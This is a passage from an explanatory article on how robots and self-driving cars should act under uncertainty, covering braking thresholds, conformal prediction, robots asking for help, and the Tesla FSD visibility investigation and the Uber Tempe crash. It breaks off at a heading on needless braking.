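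Needless braking can also cause a crash. If it carries a 1% chance of a rear-end collision that costs 500, C_brake rises from 1 to 6 and the threshold rises to about 0.006. At a collision probability of 0.005, driving on now has a lower expected cost than braking (5 versus 5.97). A later section describes vehicles whose fallbacks caused harm.

McAllister and colleagues recognised that a car that minimised only the probability of collision would never move. They suggested that the user might adjust the trade-off between safety and other aims, within a safe range. But the passenger gains most of the time saved by driving less cautiously, while a pedestrian bears much of the risk, so it would be hard to defend letting passengers choose how much a pedestrian's injury counts.

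The relative harm assigned to each error also determines how accurate the probabilities need to be. If a collision is judged a million times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold for stopping is a collision probability of about one in a million. Engineers would need many millions of labelled scenes to check a detector's probabilities at that level. The first premise therefore becomes harder to verify as the stakes rise.

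Some engineers would rather limit bad outcomes than minimise the average loss. Simeone discusses *value-at-risk*, the loss that an action stays within with, say, 99% probability. If the probability of collision is 0.005, driving on causes no loss in 99.5% of cases, so its value-at-risk at the 99% level is zero, while that of braking is 1. An agent that minimises value-at-risk therefore drives on, even though the rule is meant to be cautious.

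Value-at-risk limits how often failures occur but doesn't account for how bad they are. *Conditional value-at-risk* averages the loss over the worst 1% of cases. If the robot drives on, half of these cases are collisions and the average loss is 500, compared with 1 if it brakes, so it brakes.

### When the cause of the doubt does not matter

None of these calculations depends on whether the uncertainty comes from noise or ignorance. For a single choice with fixed losses, an agent that minimises expected loss needs only the total probability.

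In the earlier fog example, all four networks gave a 50% chance that an object was a pedestrian. For the strange object, they gave 99%, 99%, 1% and 1%. Suppose the robot will hit whatever is there if it drives on. In the fog, driving on has an expected loss of 500 under each network's estimate. For the strange object, the expected losses are 990, 990, 10 and 10, which average 500. Braking has an expected loss of 0.5 in both cases, so the robot should brake each time.

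Simeone shows that averaging the expected costs over the plausible models gives the same result as averaging the models' predicted probabilities and then computing the expected cost. This holds for any costs, because expected cost is a probability-weighted average. The predictive distribution is therefore enough for this decision.

The result applies to a single decision. Over a series of decisions, the cause of the uncertainty can matter again, since a detector that has never learned to recognise wheelchairs will miss the same wheelchair user in every frame. The cause can also matter when the robot can find out more before it acts.

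### What a second look is worth

The *value of information* is the expected loss from the best action now, minus the expected loss if the robot could look first and then choose. Looking is worthwhile if this value exceeds the loss that looking itself causes, including any loss from delay.

Suppose a needless stop carries a loss of 1, failing to brake for an obstacle carries a loss of 1,000, and the path is blocked with probability p. If a look would show for certain whether the path was clear, the robot would brake only when necessary and incur no loss. The value of the look is therefore the expected loss of the best action without it, which is the smaller of 1,000p for driving on and 1 − p for braking. When p is 0.001, the look is worth 0.999. When p is 0.5, it is worth only 0.5, because the robot would brake anyway and the look can save no more than the loss from a needless stop.

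The order reverses when the two cases are ranked by entropy, which is 0.008 nats at a probability of 0.001 and 0.693 nats at 0.5. A robot that looked wherever entropy was highest would neglect the 0.001 case, even though resolving it is worth more.

The radar from the earlier fog example is an even clearer example of this. It returned an echo from 90% of pedestrians and 10% of empty scenes, so its reading moved the probability of a pedestrian from 50% to either 90% or 10% and removed more than half of the entropy. But both probabilities are far above the threshold for braking, so the reading has no value for this decision because the robot brakes whatever the radar returns.

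At a starting probability of 0.005, the same radar is useful. An echo raises the probability to about 0.04 and the robot brakes; without an echo, it falls to about 0.0006 and the robot drives on. The expected loss falls from 0.995 to 0.60, so waiting for the radar is worthwhile if the delay adds a loss of less than about 0.40.

But the robot has to calculate this value from its own probabilities. If its detector reports 0.0001 when the true probability is 0.005, an echo appears to raise the probability only to 0.0009, still just below the threshold. The robot concludes that the radar cannot change its decision, so it does not wait for the reading that could correct its overconfidence.

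*Not All Uncertainty Matters* applies a similar calculation to a car that can consult a large, slow model over the network. The car's own software estimates each obstacle's position and how uncertain that estimate is. The system samples possible positions, plans a path for each sample, and computes the average fraction by which planning cost would fall if the uncertainty were resolved. It consults the large model only if this reduction is big enough to justify the cost and delay, and if the answer is expected to arrive in time.

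In the driving simulator CARLA, this approach halved unnecessary consultations compared with asking at fixed intervals, and raised the rate of successful trips by more than 6%. When obstacles moved, it cut travel time by up to 26%.

The calculation measures only part of the value of information. It starts from a cautious scene with an extra margin around every obstacle, so the saving mostly reflects how much shorter or smoother the path could be if the road were clearer. Learning that the road is more dangerous than expected would count as a negative gain, even though that may be the most useful thing to learn. The method also assumes that the large model's answer is better than the car's own.

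### Looking round the van

The labels "reducible" and "irreducible" can be a misleading guide to whether a robot should look again. For example, uncertainty about whether a child is behind a parked van counts as aleatoric, and therefore irreducible, but the robot may be able to resolve it by moving half a metre.

In *Object- and Task-Aware Active Perception for Safe Navigation of Mobile Manipulators*, Qian, Du and colleagues (2026) built a robot with a wheeled base and an arm with a camera on its hand. While the base drives, the arm points the camera behind boxes and round blind corners. The robot prioritises uncertain regions near its planned path and objects that may have moved since its last visit. It puts following the path ahead of getting a better view.

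In tests in cluttered rooms, this robot had less uncertainty about the parts of the map that mattered for its route, and a lower navigation risk, than versions that did not aim the camera or ignored the route when aiming it. Most of the comparison used static scenes, so it is better evidence about blind corners than about moving hazards, such as children running out from behind vans.

Conversely, a robot may be unable to reduce its model ignorance while operating, even though this kind of uncertainty is usually called reducible. It cannot normally retrain its network in the middle of a road, and it may photograph a strange object ten more times without getting any closer to knowing what the object is. On Young's account, whether uncertainty is reducible depends on the available ways of gathering data, which for a robot are its sensors, its movements and whoever it can ask.

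Young also describes a sensor reading that turns aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty without reducing the total. In a version for a robot, a warning lamp at a crossing is wired to light up either when the crossing is occupied or when it is empty, and the robot does not know which. The two wirings are equally likely, and the crossing is equally likely to be occupied or empty.

Before the robot sees the lamp, knowing the wiring would not help, so all of its uncertainty about the crossing is data noise. Once it sees that the lamp is lit, the chance that the crossing is occupied is still 50%, but knowing the wiring would now tell the robot whether it is occupied, so all of the uncertainty is ignorance. The robot should still brake, but it would now be useful to ask how the lamp works, if anyone nearby knows.

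### Caution when the probability itself is in doubt

One objection to the claim that only the total matters is that a robot should be more careful when its networks disagree. Suppose four networks each give a collision probability of 0.0008. Four others give 0.0001, 0.0001, 0.0001 and 0.0029, which also average 0.0008. This average is below the threshold, so a robot following the expected-cost rule would drive on in both cases.

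A worst-case rule considers every plausible probability and chooses the action whose highest expected loss is lowest. When the networks agree, the expected loss is 0.8 for driving on and about 1 for braking, so the robot drives on. When they disagree, the expected loss of driving on could be 2.9, so the robot brakes.

Using the average probability, the expected loss is about 1 for braking and 0.8 for driving on, so this extra caution is a mistake unless the average is unreliable. It is reasonable to suspect that an average over neural networks is unreliable, because nobody has shown that four networks trained from different starting points should count equally.

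Simeone gives a condition under which the worst-case rule comes with a guarantee. If the set of plausible distributions contains the true one with 95% probability, then with at least 95% probability the real expected cost will be no higher than the calculated worst case. One way to build such a set is to count how often each outcome followed the same observation and to allow a margin around the observed frequencies. With two possible outcomes and n examples, the margin at 95% is

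r = √[(2 log 2 + log 20) / (2n)].

After 10,000 examples, the margin is about 0.015. Even if none of those examples contained a child, the set would include a probability of 1.5%, fifteen times the braking threshold, so the robot would always brake. Reducing the margin to 0.0005 would take nearly nine million examples of the same observation.

That formula is meant for any pair of outcomes, and a method designed for rare events does much better. After 10,000 examples without a child, the standard 95% upper limit is about 0.0003, which is low enough for the robot to drive on. The robot's behaviour therefore depends on which method the engineer uses to decide what is plausible.

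An ensemble's disagreement offers no such guarantee. Experiments by Jiménez and colleagues suggest that the disagreement is too small, and if every network makes the same mistake, the worst case among them is also wrong. Worst-case planning over an ensemble protects the robot only against possibilities to which at least one network gives significant probability.

### Going back to familiar conditions

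Another reply is that a robot need not understand an unfamiliar situation if it can leave it. McAllister and colleagues describe model ignorance as a measure of "familiarity", meaning how close a new situation is to those the network was trained on. A delivery robot that meets its first snowy path could turn back to a cleared street, where its safety would no longer depend on what it knows about snow.

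This gives the ignorance estimate a practical use that the total probability lacks. In fog, turning back may not help, because the next street is probably foggy too. If the network never saw this kind of road in training, a different road may solve the problem. The robot must still be able to turn back safely, and its estimate must respond to unfamiliar conditions, which it did not always do in the earlier tests.

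A robot's goal can make it rational to approach places where its confidence is low. Sansoni and Tosetti describe systems that send robots towards the places where their image-labelling network is least confident, to collect data there. This suits a robot whose job is to improve its map or its network, if it can approach safely. A car carrying passengers towards a school crossing should instead treat low confidence as a reason to keep away.

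## What happened when robots acted on their confidence

According to the expected-cost argument, a robot should act on its uncertainty when the probabilities are accurate and the fallback works. Researchers have tested this on drones, model cars, robot arms and simulated traffic. The trials from before 2025 used networks that are now outdated, but newer work still builds on their designs.

### Slowing down when unsure

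A robot that learns to avoid obstacles has to hit some of them first. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, tried to make those collisions gentle. They trained networks to predict, from a small camera image and a planned series of movements, whether the robot would hit something in the next one to two seconds. Each network outputs a score s, which the logistic function L(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ) turns into a probability. The planner then used

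collision probability = L(mean score + λ × standard deviation of the scores),

where the scores come from several networks trained on resampled data and run with dropout. It multiplied this probability by a cost that grew with the square of the robot's speed. Where the networks disagreed, moving slowly was therefore the cheapest option.

Suppose two networks output scores of −6 and −2, which correspond to collision probabilities of 0.2% and 11.9%. The mean score is −4 and the standard deviation is 2. With λ = 0, the planner ignores the disagreement and uses 1.8%. With λ = 1, it uses 11.9%, and with λ = 2, it uses 50%.

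In simulation, a small drone had to fly past a cylinder at 0.5 metres per second. With λ = 0, it learned to fly at nearly that speed but crashed at high speed while learning. Raising λ reduced the speed of the crashes, but a large λ also slowed the drone's learning.

Kahn and colleagues tested whether any extra caution would have worked as well by replacing the standard deviation term with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made the drone fly worse without making it safer. A constant of 100 made it much safer but also made it fly much worse. The benefit therefore came from being more cautious where the standard deviation was higher, which a fixed penalty cannot do.

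The hardware results were weaker. A real drone flying around one obstacle had substantially fewer collisions with λ = 2, especially at high speed, but it had not reached its target performance when training ended. A pilot took over when a crash was imminent, and the software counted every takeover as a collision. A model car with λ = 1 had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second than one with λ = 0. By the end, both versions completed almost 70% of their runs. The researchers tested each version in only two experiments, with about 15 minutes of driving in each, so the 13% difference could easily be due to chance.

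Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, gave a vision-guided robot a fallback for unfamiliar places. To detect them, they used a separate network called an autoencoder, which compresses an image and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder reconstructs familiar kinds of image well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests a new kind of place. The robot then switched from its learned navigation to a simpler, safe behaviour. In familiar places, trusting the learned navigation let it travel 50% faster than the safe behaviour alone would have allowed. This figure does not measure how many crashes the fallback prevented.

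Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, made a car in the driving simulator CARLA slow down or stop when its *decision confidence* was low. To measure this, they sampled many sets of weights for the car's steering network and calculated the share of the sampled networks that would steer close to the chosen direction. If half of the networks would swerve left around an obstacle and half right, their average would steer the car straight into it, but decision confidence would be low.

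A self-driving car started 40 metres from an obstacle, in conditions its training had not covered. It slowed and alerted the operator when its decision confidence was below 70%, and braked and signalled the operator to take over when it was below 60%. It also slowed when decision confidence was at least 70% but mutual information was above 0.45. The car drove safely in 90% of runs with these rules, give or take five points, and in none without them. In familiar conditions, it remained safe in every run and never signalled for a takeover.

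These are large gains with no false alarms in the familiar setting. But Michelmore and colleagues chose the thresholds after watching how uncertainty rose as the car approached an obstacle, so the result does not show that they would work for another kind of hazard.

### Roads unlike the training roads

By 2020, two leading driving networks could complete almost every trip in a simulated town they had not seen, if its roads were of a familiar kind. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) built a harder test in the CARLA simulator. The networks learned from demonstrations in one town, then had to drive on hills, roundabouts and turns at unusual angles that were absent from the demonstrations.

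Each network in the ensemble scores a plan by its likelihood, or how probable it is that an expert driver would have driven that way. The car can choose the plan with the highest average log-likelihood, or judge each plan by the lowest likelihood any network gives it. The table compares the success rates of these two rules with those of a single network and of a rule that judges each plan by its highest likelihood.

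| How the car rates a plan | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Most optimistic network | 69% | 75% | 6% |
| Average log-likelihood | 84% | 98% | 38% |
| Most pessimistic network | 87% | 88% | 42% |

Each figure comes from 40 to 70 runs, and some margins of error exceed ten points. Averaging and pessimism did about equally well, and both beat the single network most clearly on hills and roundabouts. Even the best rule failed on more than half of the roundabout trips.

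Filos and colleagues also tested whether uncertainty gave warning of a crash. For each method, they took 50 scenes that ended in a crash and measured the uncertainty four seconds before it. The variance of the ensemble's log-likelihoods was a useful warning signal, but a single network's likelihood was not. In another experiment, the car requested a demonstration whenever this variance passed a threshold, and learned from it. Its success on the hardest tasks rose with the number of demonstrations. The simulator's autopilot provided the demonstrations, so the experiment did not test whether a human could respond in time.

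### Conformal prediction, step by step

The thresholds in these trials came from tuning. *Conformal prediction* instead calculates a threshold from recorded errors, so the engineer can choose the failure rate in advance.

Suppose a network predicts where a pedestrian will be in one second. An engineer wants to draw a circle around the predicted position that contains the actual one 80% of the time.

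1. Collect some *calibration cases* that played no part in training. Here there are nine.
2. Measure the network's error in each case and sort the errors. Here they are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.6 metres.
3. Calculate the rank p = ⌈(k + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, where k is the number of cases, δ is the allowed failure rate and the brackets mean rounding up. Here p = ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8.
4. Use the error with that rank as the radius for every new pedestrian. The eighth smallest error is 0.9 metres.

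If a tenth pedestrian comes from the same conditions as the first nine, the tenth error is equally likely to rank anywhere from smallest to largest among the ten. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest, in which case it is no larger than 0.9 metres. This holds however the network works and however accurate it is, although a less accurate network gets larger circles.

For a 90% target, the rank is 9 and the radius grows to 1.6 metres. For 95%, the rank is 10, but there are only nine errors, so the method returns an infinitely large circle. The engineer needs at least 19 cases for a finite circle at 95%.

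The same steps work for a choice between options. Here the error is one minus the probability the network gave to the correct option. If step 4 gives an error of 0.7, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 30%. This can leave one option or several.

The guarantee is that, on average over many repetitions of the whole procedure with fresh calibration cases each time, the set contains the true answer at least as often as the engineer specified. This requires the new and calibration cases to be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probabilities. Independent cases from the same conditions are exchangeable.

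The coverage is an average, so it does not make any particular scene safe. If children are rare among the pedestrians, the circle could contain most adults but usually fail to contain children.

The guarantee does not hold under a distribution shift either. If snow doubled every error, only four of the nine calibration errors above would still fit inside the 0.9-metre circle. The calibration cases may also be unrepresentative by chance. With nine cases and an 80% target, the true coverage rate varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points.

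### Planning around people

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, steered simulated robots around pedestrians. A network predicts each pedestrian's path, and conformal prediction gives the radius of a circle around the predicted position at each future time step. The planner keeps the robot at least a safety distance outside every circle and replans at every step.

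A trip has many steps, and one bad prediction can cause a collision. Lindemann and colleagues therefore divided the allowed failure rate among the steps. In one test, they divided 5% over 20 steps, which allowed 0.25% per step. With 2,000 calibration cases, each circle's radius was the 1,996th smallest error. This method is safe but makes the circles larger than necessary, because bad predictions tend to occur on the same trips. All the predictions stayed within their circles on 498 of 500 test paths, or 99.6%, compared with a target of 95%.

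In a second test, a car crossed a junction with four pedestrians in CARLA. It violated the safety distance in one of 100 runs, and the theory allowed five. But the setup did not quite follow the theory. The researchers used the smallest radius found for each look-ahead time, let the planner break the distance rule at a penalty when it found no other way, and calculated the radii for 30 of the drive's 60 steps. They also did not run a planner that ignored uncertainty, so the test does not show how many violations the circles prevented.

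The proof assumes that the robot does not change how pedestrians move. But a person may stop or step back when a car approaches, and the calibration cases would not reflect that. Large circles can also block every route, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) continues this work with two more planners for changing surroundings.

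A robot can revise its uncertainty while watching someone walk, instead of fixing it in advance. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues assume that a person is heading for one of several known goals. They model the probability of each possible step as proportional to exp(βQ), where Q measures how well the step serves the goal and β describes how directly the person goes there.

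Suppose a shopper can step towards a shelf or away from it, and Q is higher by 2 for the step towards it. The model assigns that step a probability of 95% if β = 1.5 and 55% if β = 0.1. If the robot initially considers both values of β equally likely and the shopper steps away, Bayes' rule raises the probability of β = 0.1 from 50% to about 90%. The robot then predicts a much wider range of positions for the shopper and leaves more room.

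Lu and colleagues run this on a graphics processor, updating the predictions 125 times a second, and demonstrated it on a real robot moving among several people. One of their planners heavily penalizes any position with at least a 10% probability of collision. This threshold is a hundred times the braking threshold in the earlier car example. It may be acceptable for a slow indoor robot but would not be for a car.

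These planners account for uncertainty about where people will go, while *Gaussian Mixture-Based Inverse Perception Contract for Uncertainty-Aware Robot Navigation* (Du, Kim and Lyu, 2026) addresses errors about where obstacles are now. The method leaves the perception software unchanged and adds a small network that takes the software's obstacle map and outputs several ellipses that together should contain the real obstacles. The planner keeps the robot out of these ellipses. Earlier versions used one ellipse, which works for a single position. But if an obstacle could be in either of two places, one ellipse covering both also blocks the free space between them.

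Training rewards the network for covering real obstacles and penalises it for covering free space. The theory bounds how often obstacles fall outside the ellipses on average over a trial, and assumes that a fixed controller produced the trials. A planner that steers by the ellipses may take the robot to places the fixed controller would not. The network receives only the points that perception has marked as obstacles. If perception misses a chair completely, the network can cover it only if it has learned where such misses tend to occur.

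### Asking a person

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask a question. In one example, someone tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a probability, and the software removes those that fall below the conformal threshold. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the person to choose.

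For a task with several steps, the calibration uses the lowest probability that the model gave to a correct option at any step, so that the guarantee covers the whole task. Ren and colleagues labelled 400 examples for calibration, which took up to four hours. Because a calibration set can be unrepresentative by chance, they also tightened the threshold until they were 99% sure that the target rate would hold for that particular set.

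The researchers tested two real robots. One, an arm, sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, only some of which the language model knew. The other worked in an office kitchen. The table compares the conformal method with a robot that never asks for help and with a rule that adds options in order of probability until their total passes a target. The researchers adjusted this rule to match the conformal method's success rate.

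| Task and rule | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, conformal | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting, running total | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting, never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, conformal | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, running total | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

The plans met their targets of 75% for sorting and 85% for the kitchen. Asking for help raised task completion by 36 points in sorting and 25 in the kitchen. In simulation, where a robot arm followed vague instructions such as "a few blocks", the conformal rule also came closest to its target success rate overall.

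The robots asked many unnecessary questions, though. In the kitchen, the robot that never asked planned correctly 62% of the time, so help was needed in about 38% of cases. The conformal robot asked for help in 67% of cases, so in at least 29% its first choice would probably have been fine. A person who gets that many needless questions may stop reading them carefully, and the guarantee assumes that the person always answers correctly.

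The guarantee also covers only the plan. It assumes that the language model receives a correct description of the objects and that the robot can carry out the chosen step. In the kitchen, 87% of plans were correct but the robot completed only 76% of tasks.

The language models in these tests are long outdated, but it still matters that a worse model led to more questions instead of more wrong plans. GPT-3.5 was biased towards the last two options on the list, whatever they were, yet the method met its target for correct plans because the robot asked questions in 86% of cases.

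### Confidence in vision-language-action models

Many newer robots use a *vision-language-action model*, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. It is harder for these robots to ask for help in the same way, because a person who can choose between two bowls can't choose between two wrist angles several times a second.

The network's confidence in a movement is also a poor predictor of whether the task will succeed. If a robot can reach a cup equally well from the left or the right, the network may assign each movement only 50% confidence, although both would work. It may also assign high confidence to every movement while the robot reaches for the wrong cup.

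In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) report what they describe as the first study of how well these models' confidence matches their chance of success. They found that the models were miscalibrated and proposed two lightweight remedies. The first averages a model's confidence over several wordings of the same instruction. The second is a version of Platt scaling, which fits a simple curve from confidence to observed success. They fit the curve separately for each part of the movement, since a model may be overconfident about the gripper but not about the wrist.

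Work from 2026 trains confidence on whether the robot finished its task. *VLAConf* (2026) scores how well successful demonstrations cover the current situation, then uses recorded successes and failures to turn that score into a probability. *CalVLA* (November 2026) trains the model's own confidence on task outcomes, so the robot does not need a separate failure detector. *CalVLA* also cites other 2026 systems, including ActProbe, which is designed to detect failures early; INSIGHT, which triggers requests for help; and CycleVLA, which returns to an earlier part of the task.

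*CalVLA* warns that researchers must judge a robot's confidence and performance together. A well-calibrated robot can still fail at most of its tasks, and training that improves calibration could make its movements worse.

False alarms need the same attention, because they can outnumber real ones when failures are rare. Suppose a robot fails in 50 of 1,000 tasks, and its detector catches 80% of the failures but also interrupts 10% of the successful tasks. The detector will raise 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about 70% of its alarms will be false even though it catches 80% of the failures.

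### Scanning again before moving

Sometimes a robot can resolve its doubt by taking another reading. Korchi and Waga (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Sequential Verification for Sensing-Efficient Robot Navigation under Perception Uncertainty*, simulated a robot that moves across a grid and may scan up to 32 times before each step. If the evidence is still too weak by then, it abandons the mission. Every scan gives a noisy reading z for each visible cell, which averages +1 if the cell is occupied and −1 if it is free. The robot adds up the evidence

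E = sum of 2z / σ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. It treats a cell as free once E falls to −log(N / δ), where N is the number of cells on the map and δ is the allowed chance of a collision, here 5%.

On a map of 512 by 512 cells, this limit is about −15.5. The evidence for a free cell falls by an average of 2 / σ² per scan, so the robot needs about three scans to reach the limit when σ = 0.6 and about eleven when σ = 1.2.

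The limit allows the robot to check after every scan, which would normally be a mistake because a robot that stops as soon as the readings look good will sometimes stop on a lucky streak. For an occupied cell, the average of e⁻ᴱ stays at 1 however many scans the robot takes, so by Ville's inequality the chance of ever reaching the limit is at most δ / N. Adding this up over all cells gives at most a 5% chance of a collision on the whole trip.

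The researchers ran 324 missions on 18 maps that they had not used for tuning.

| When the robot moves | Collisions | Scans per mission |
|---|---|---|
| After one scan | 8.6% | 51 |
| After two scans | 1.2% | 108 |
| After four scans | 0% | 224 |
| When estimated risk is below a tuned threshold | 2.8% | 55 |
| When the evidence reaches the limit | 0% | 123 |

The evidence rule used 45% fewer scans than taking four scans everywhere. The tuned threshold, the simplest way of acting on confidence, needed even fewer scans but caused nine collisions. Most of the saving came in easy conditions. When both rules used the same route planning, the saving was 71% at the lowest noise level and 14% at the highest. Zero collisions in 324 missions is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 0.9%.

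On 12 further maps, the robot completed 208 of 216 missions using the evidence rule and ran out of time on the other eight. It also completed 208 using the four-scan rule, but it collided twice.

Korchi and Waga then gave the sensor a persistent error. Each cell's readings were off by the same amount in every scan, so averaging them could not remove the error as it would random noise. The robot completed none of its 54 missions.

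A robot can also choose movements that help it see better. In *UNSEEN*, Faraci, Camurri and colleagues (2026) built a drone that navigates with one forward-facing camera. When a blank wall or a fast turn gives the camera few details to track, the drone loses its position. UNSEEN passes the uncertainty about the drone's position and map to the planner, which looks for routes that make progress and keep the estimates accurate. In simulations and real flights, this planning made the estimates up to 45% more accurate than existing methods did, and the drone completed all its tasks.

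### Splitting the uncertainty or using the total

None of these trials shows whether separating the two kinds of uncertainty helps. Showing that would require running the same robot twice in the same scenes, once acting on the averaged prediction alone and once also using a separate score for epistemic uncertainty. Both versions would have to stop or ask for help equally often, because a robot can always make itself safer by stopping more.

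Kahn and colleagues come close, but their baseline did not use the total uncertainty. In the example with scores of −6 and −2, the two networks' collision probabilities average 6.1%. The baseline averaged the scores before converting them to a probability, which gave 1.8% and discarded most of the effect of the networks' disagreement. A planner using the 6.1% would also have slowed down more than the baseline did.

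The same problem affects the driving plans. Suppose two networks give one plan likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.001, and both give another plan 0.3. The first plan has the higher ordinary average, 0.45 to 0.3. But Filos and colleagues averaged the logarithms, which is equivalent to comparing the geometric means, 0.03 and 0.3, so their car would choose the second plan. Their "average" rule therefore already penalised disagreement, which may be why it did as well as the pessimistic one. In their crash-warning test, they compared the ensemble's variance with a single network's likelihood, not with the ensemble's own total uncertainty.

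Michelmore and colleagues used decision confidence and mutual information together and did not report what each contributed. The robots that asked for help used only total uncertainty. An ambiguous instruction and a weak language model each left several options on the list, and the person's answer resolved either problem.

The persistent-error test is the best reason to think the cause of uncertainty can matter. Scanning again worked when the errors were random and failed when they recurred. But the robot had no estimate of which kind of error it faced, so it kept scanning in both cases.

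## Vehicles that missed their own blindness, and vehicles that stopped

Cars on public roads have made both errors that the braking rule tries to balance. Some drove on at speed after glare or dust blinded their cameras, and others braked or stood still when they could have kept going. The public records don't show that these vehicles used Bayesian networks or ensembles to estimate their uncertainty. But the cases are evidence of what happens when a vehicle misjudges its own abilities or responds badly to uncertainty, whatever method produced the estimate.

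### Alerts that came too late

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) drives the car, but a human driver must supervise and be ready to take over at any time. In mid-2021, Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It then added a *degradation detection system*, software meant to recognise when the cameras can no longer see well and warn the driver. This is a sensible safeguard because when the cameras miss a vehicle completely, the planner has no confidence score to act on.

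In October 2024, NHTSA, the US vehicle regulator, opened an investigation into Tesla's FSD after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one of them, a Tesla using FSD struck and killed a pedestrian. By the time NHTSA closed this first stage on March 18, 2026, it had counted nine crashes, including the fatal one. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

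A last-moment alert is of little use. Suppose a driver needs three seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake. At 30 metres per second, the car travels 90 metres before it starts to slow. If the alert comes one second before the crash, the car hits before the driver can brake.

The fatal crash happened on November 28, 2023. Tesla filed its report on June 27, 2024, and began developing an update to the detector the next day. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. That is a weak result, since it leaves out the other six crashes and "affected" may mean less than "prevented." NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it, and it has concerns about the updated detector as well as the original.

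Nine crashes cannot show how often the detector fails, because when it warns a driver in time, there is usually no crash to report. Tesla also described limits in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying crashes like these consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. The cases do establish that ordinary glare and dust can make the detector fail.

The inquiry is now an Engineering Analysis (EA26002), a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. NHTSA is examining an estimated 3,203,754 cars and six more recent incidents that may be related. In a July 2 letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency wrote that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for stepping in. It asked why a 2024 update had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow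 and removed its chime.

The letter also asks for the confidence threshold that triggers each alert, and for the detector's counts of correct alerts, false alerts and misses. It asks what Tesla changed to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and about any trade-offs the company observed. These are the right questions, because raising the threshold to cut false alarms also makes the software miss more real hazards or react to them later.

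NHTSA also wants all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system.

Tesla's answers were due on August 12. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of them, including those on alert thresholds and needless braking. The memo, dated August 6, appears to be the latest official document in the case. By early December 2026, there was no public sign of a recall, a closure or Tesla's answers.

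### Emergency braking held back in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, the software in an Uber test car did not brake for a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, although it had detected her in time to stop. According to the NTSB, the software first detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, when the car, a modified Volvo travelling at 45 mph, was about 100 metres away. With firm braking, a car at that speed can stop in about 30 metres.

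The software first classified her as a vehicle, and later also as an unknown object and as a bicyclist. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that each time the label changed, the software treated her as a new object and lost the record of where she had been. It also assumed that unknown objects were standing still. As a result, it could not work out that she was walking into the car's path.

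The changing labels were a sign of uncertainty, but the car did not need the right label to predict a collision. Suppose the software had given 40% to vehicle, 35% to bicyclist and 25% to something else. Whichever label was correct, the object had been moving across the road towards the car's lane. If the software had kept the woman's past positions when the label changed, it could have been fairly sure of a collision while still unsure what she was.

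The software determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for its braking system to prevent it. Uber's design did not allow emergency braking merely to make a crash less severe, and relied on the human operator to take control. According to IEEE Spectrum, Uber's engineers had added a feature called "action suppression" to avoid unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The Volvo's own collision-avoidance systems were inactive during the test. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, looked up about one second before the crash. The car struck the pedestrian at 39 mph and killed her.

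Uber's engineers had reason to worry that a car braking hard for nothing might cause a crash behind it. But by that point the probability of a collision was close to one, far above any sensible threshold for braking, even if braking could only make the crash less severe.

Even late braking could have slowed the car to about 20 mph before it hit the pedestrian, leaving it with little more than a quarter of the energy it had in the actual crash. This rough calculation assumes that the brakes took 0.3 seconds to respond and then slowed the car by 7 metres per second every second.

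Holding back the brakes also made the operator the only fallback, and Uber had weakened that fallback. The NTSB found that the company had removed the second operator from its test cars. Uber could review how operators behaved but rarely did. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system. Uber made many changes to the software after the crash, and this design is no longer in use, but engineers who suppress false alarms still have to consider who will respond when a hazard is real.

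### Braking for an empty road

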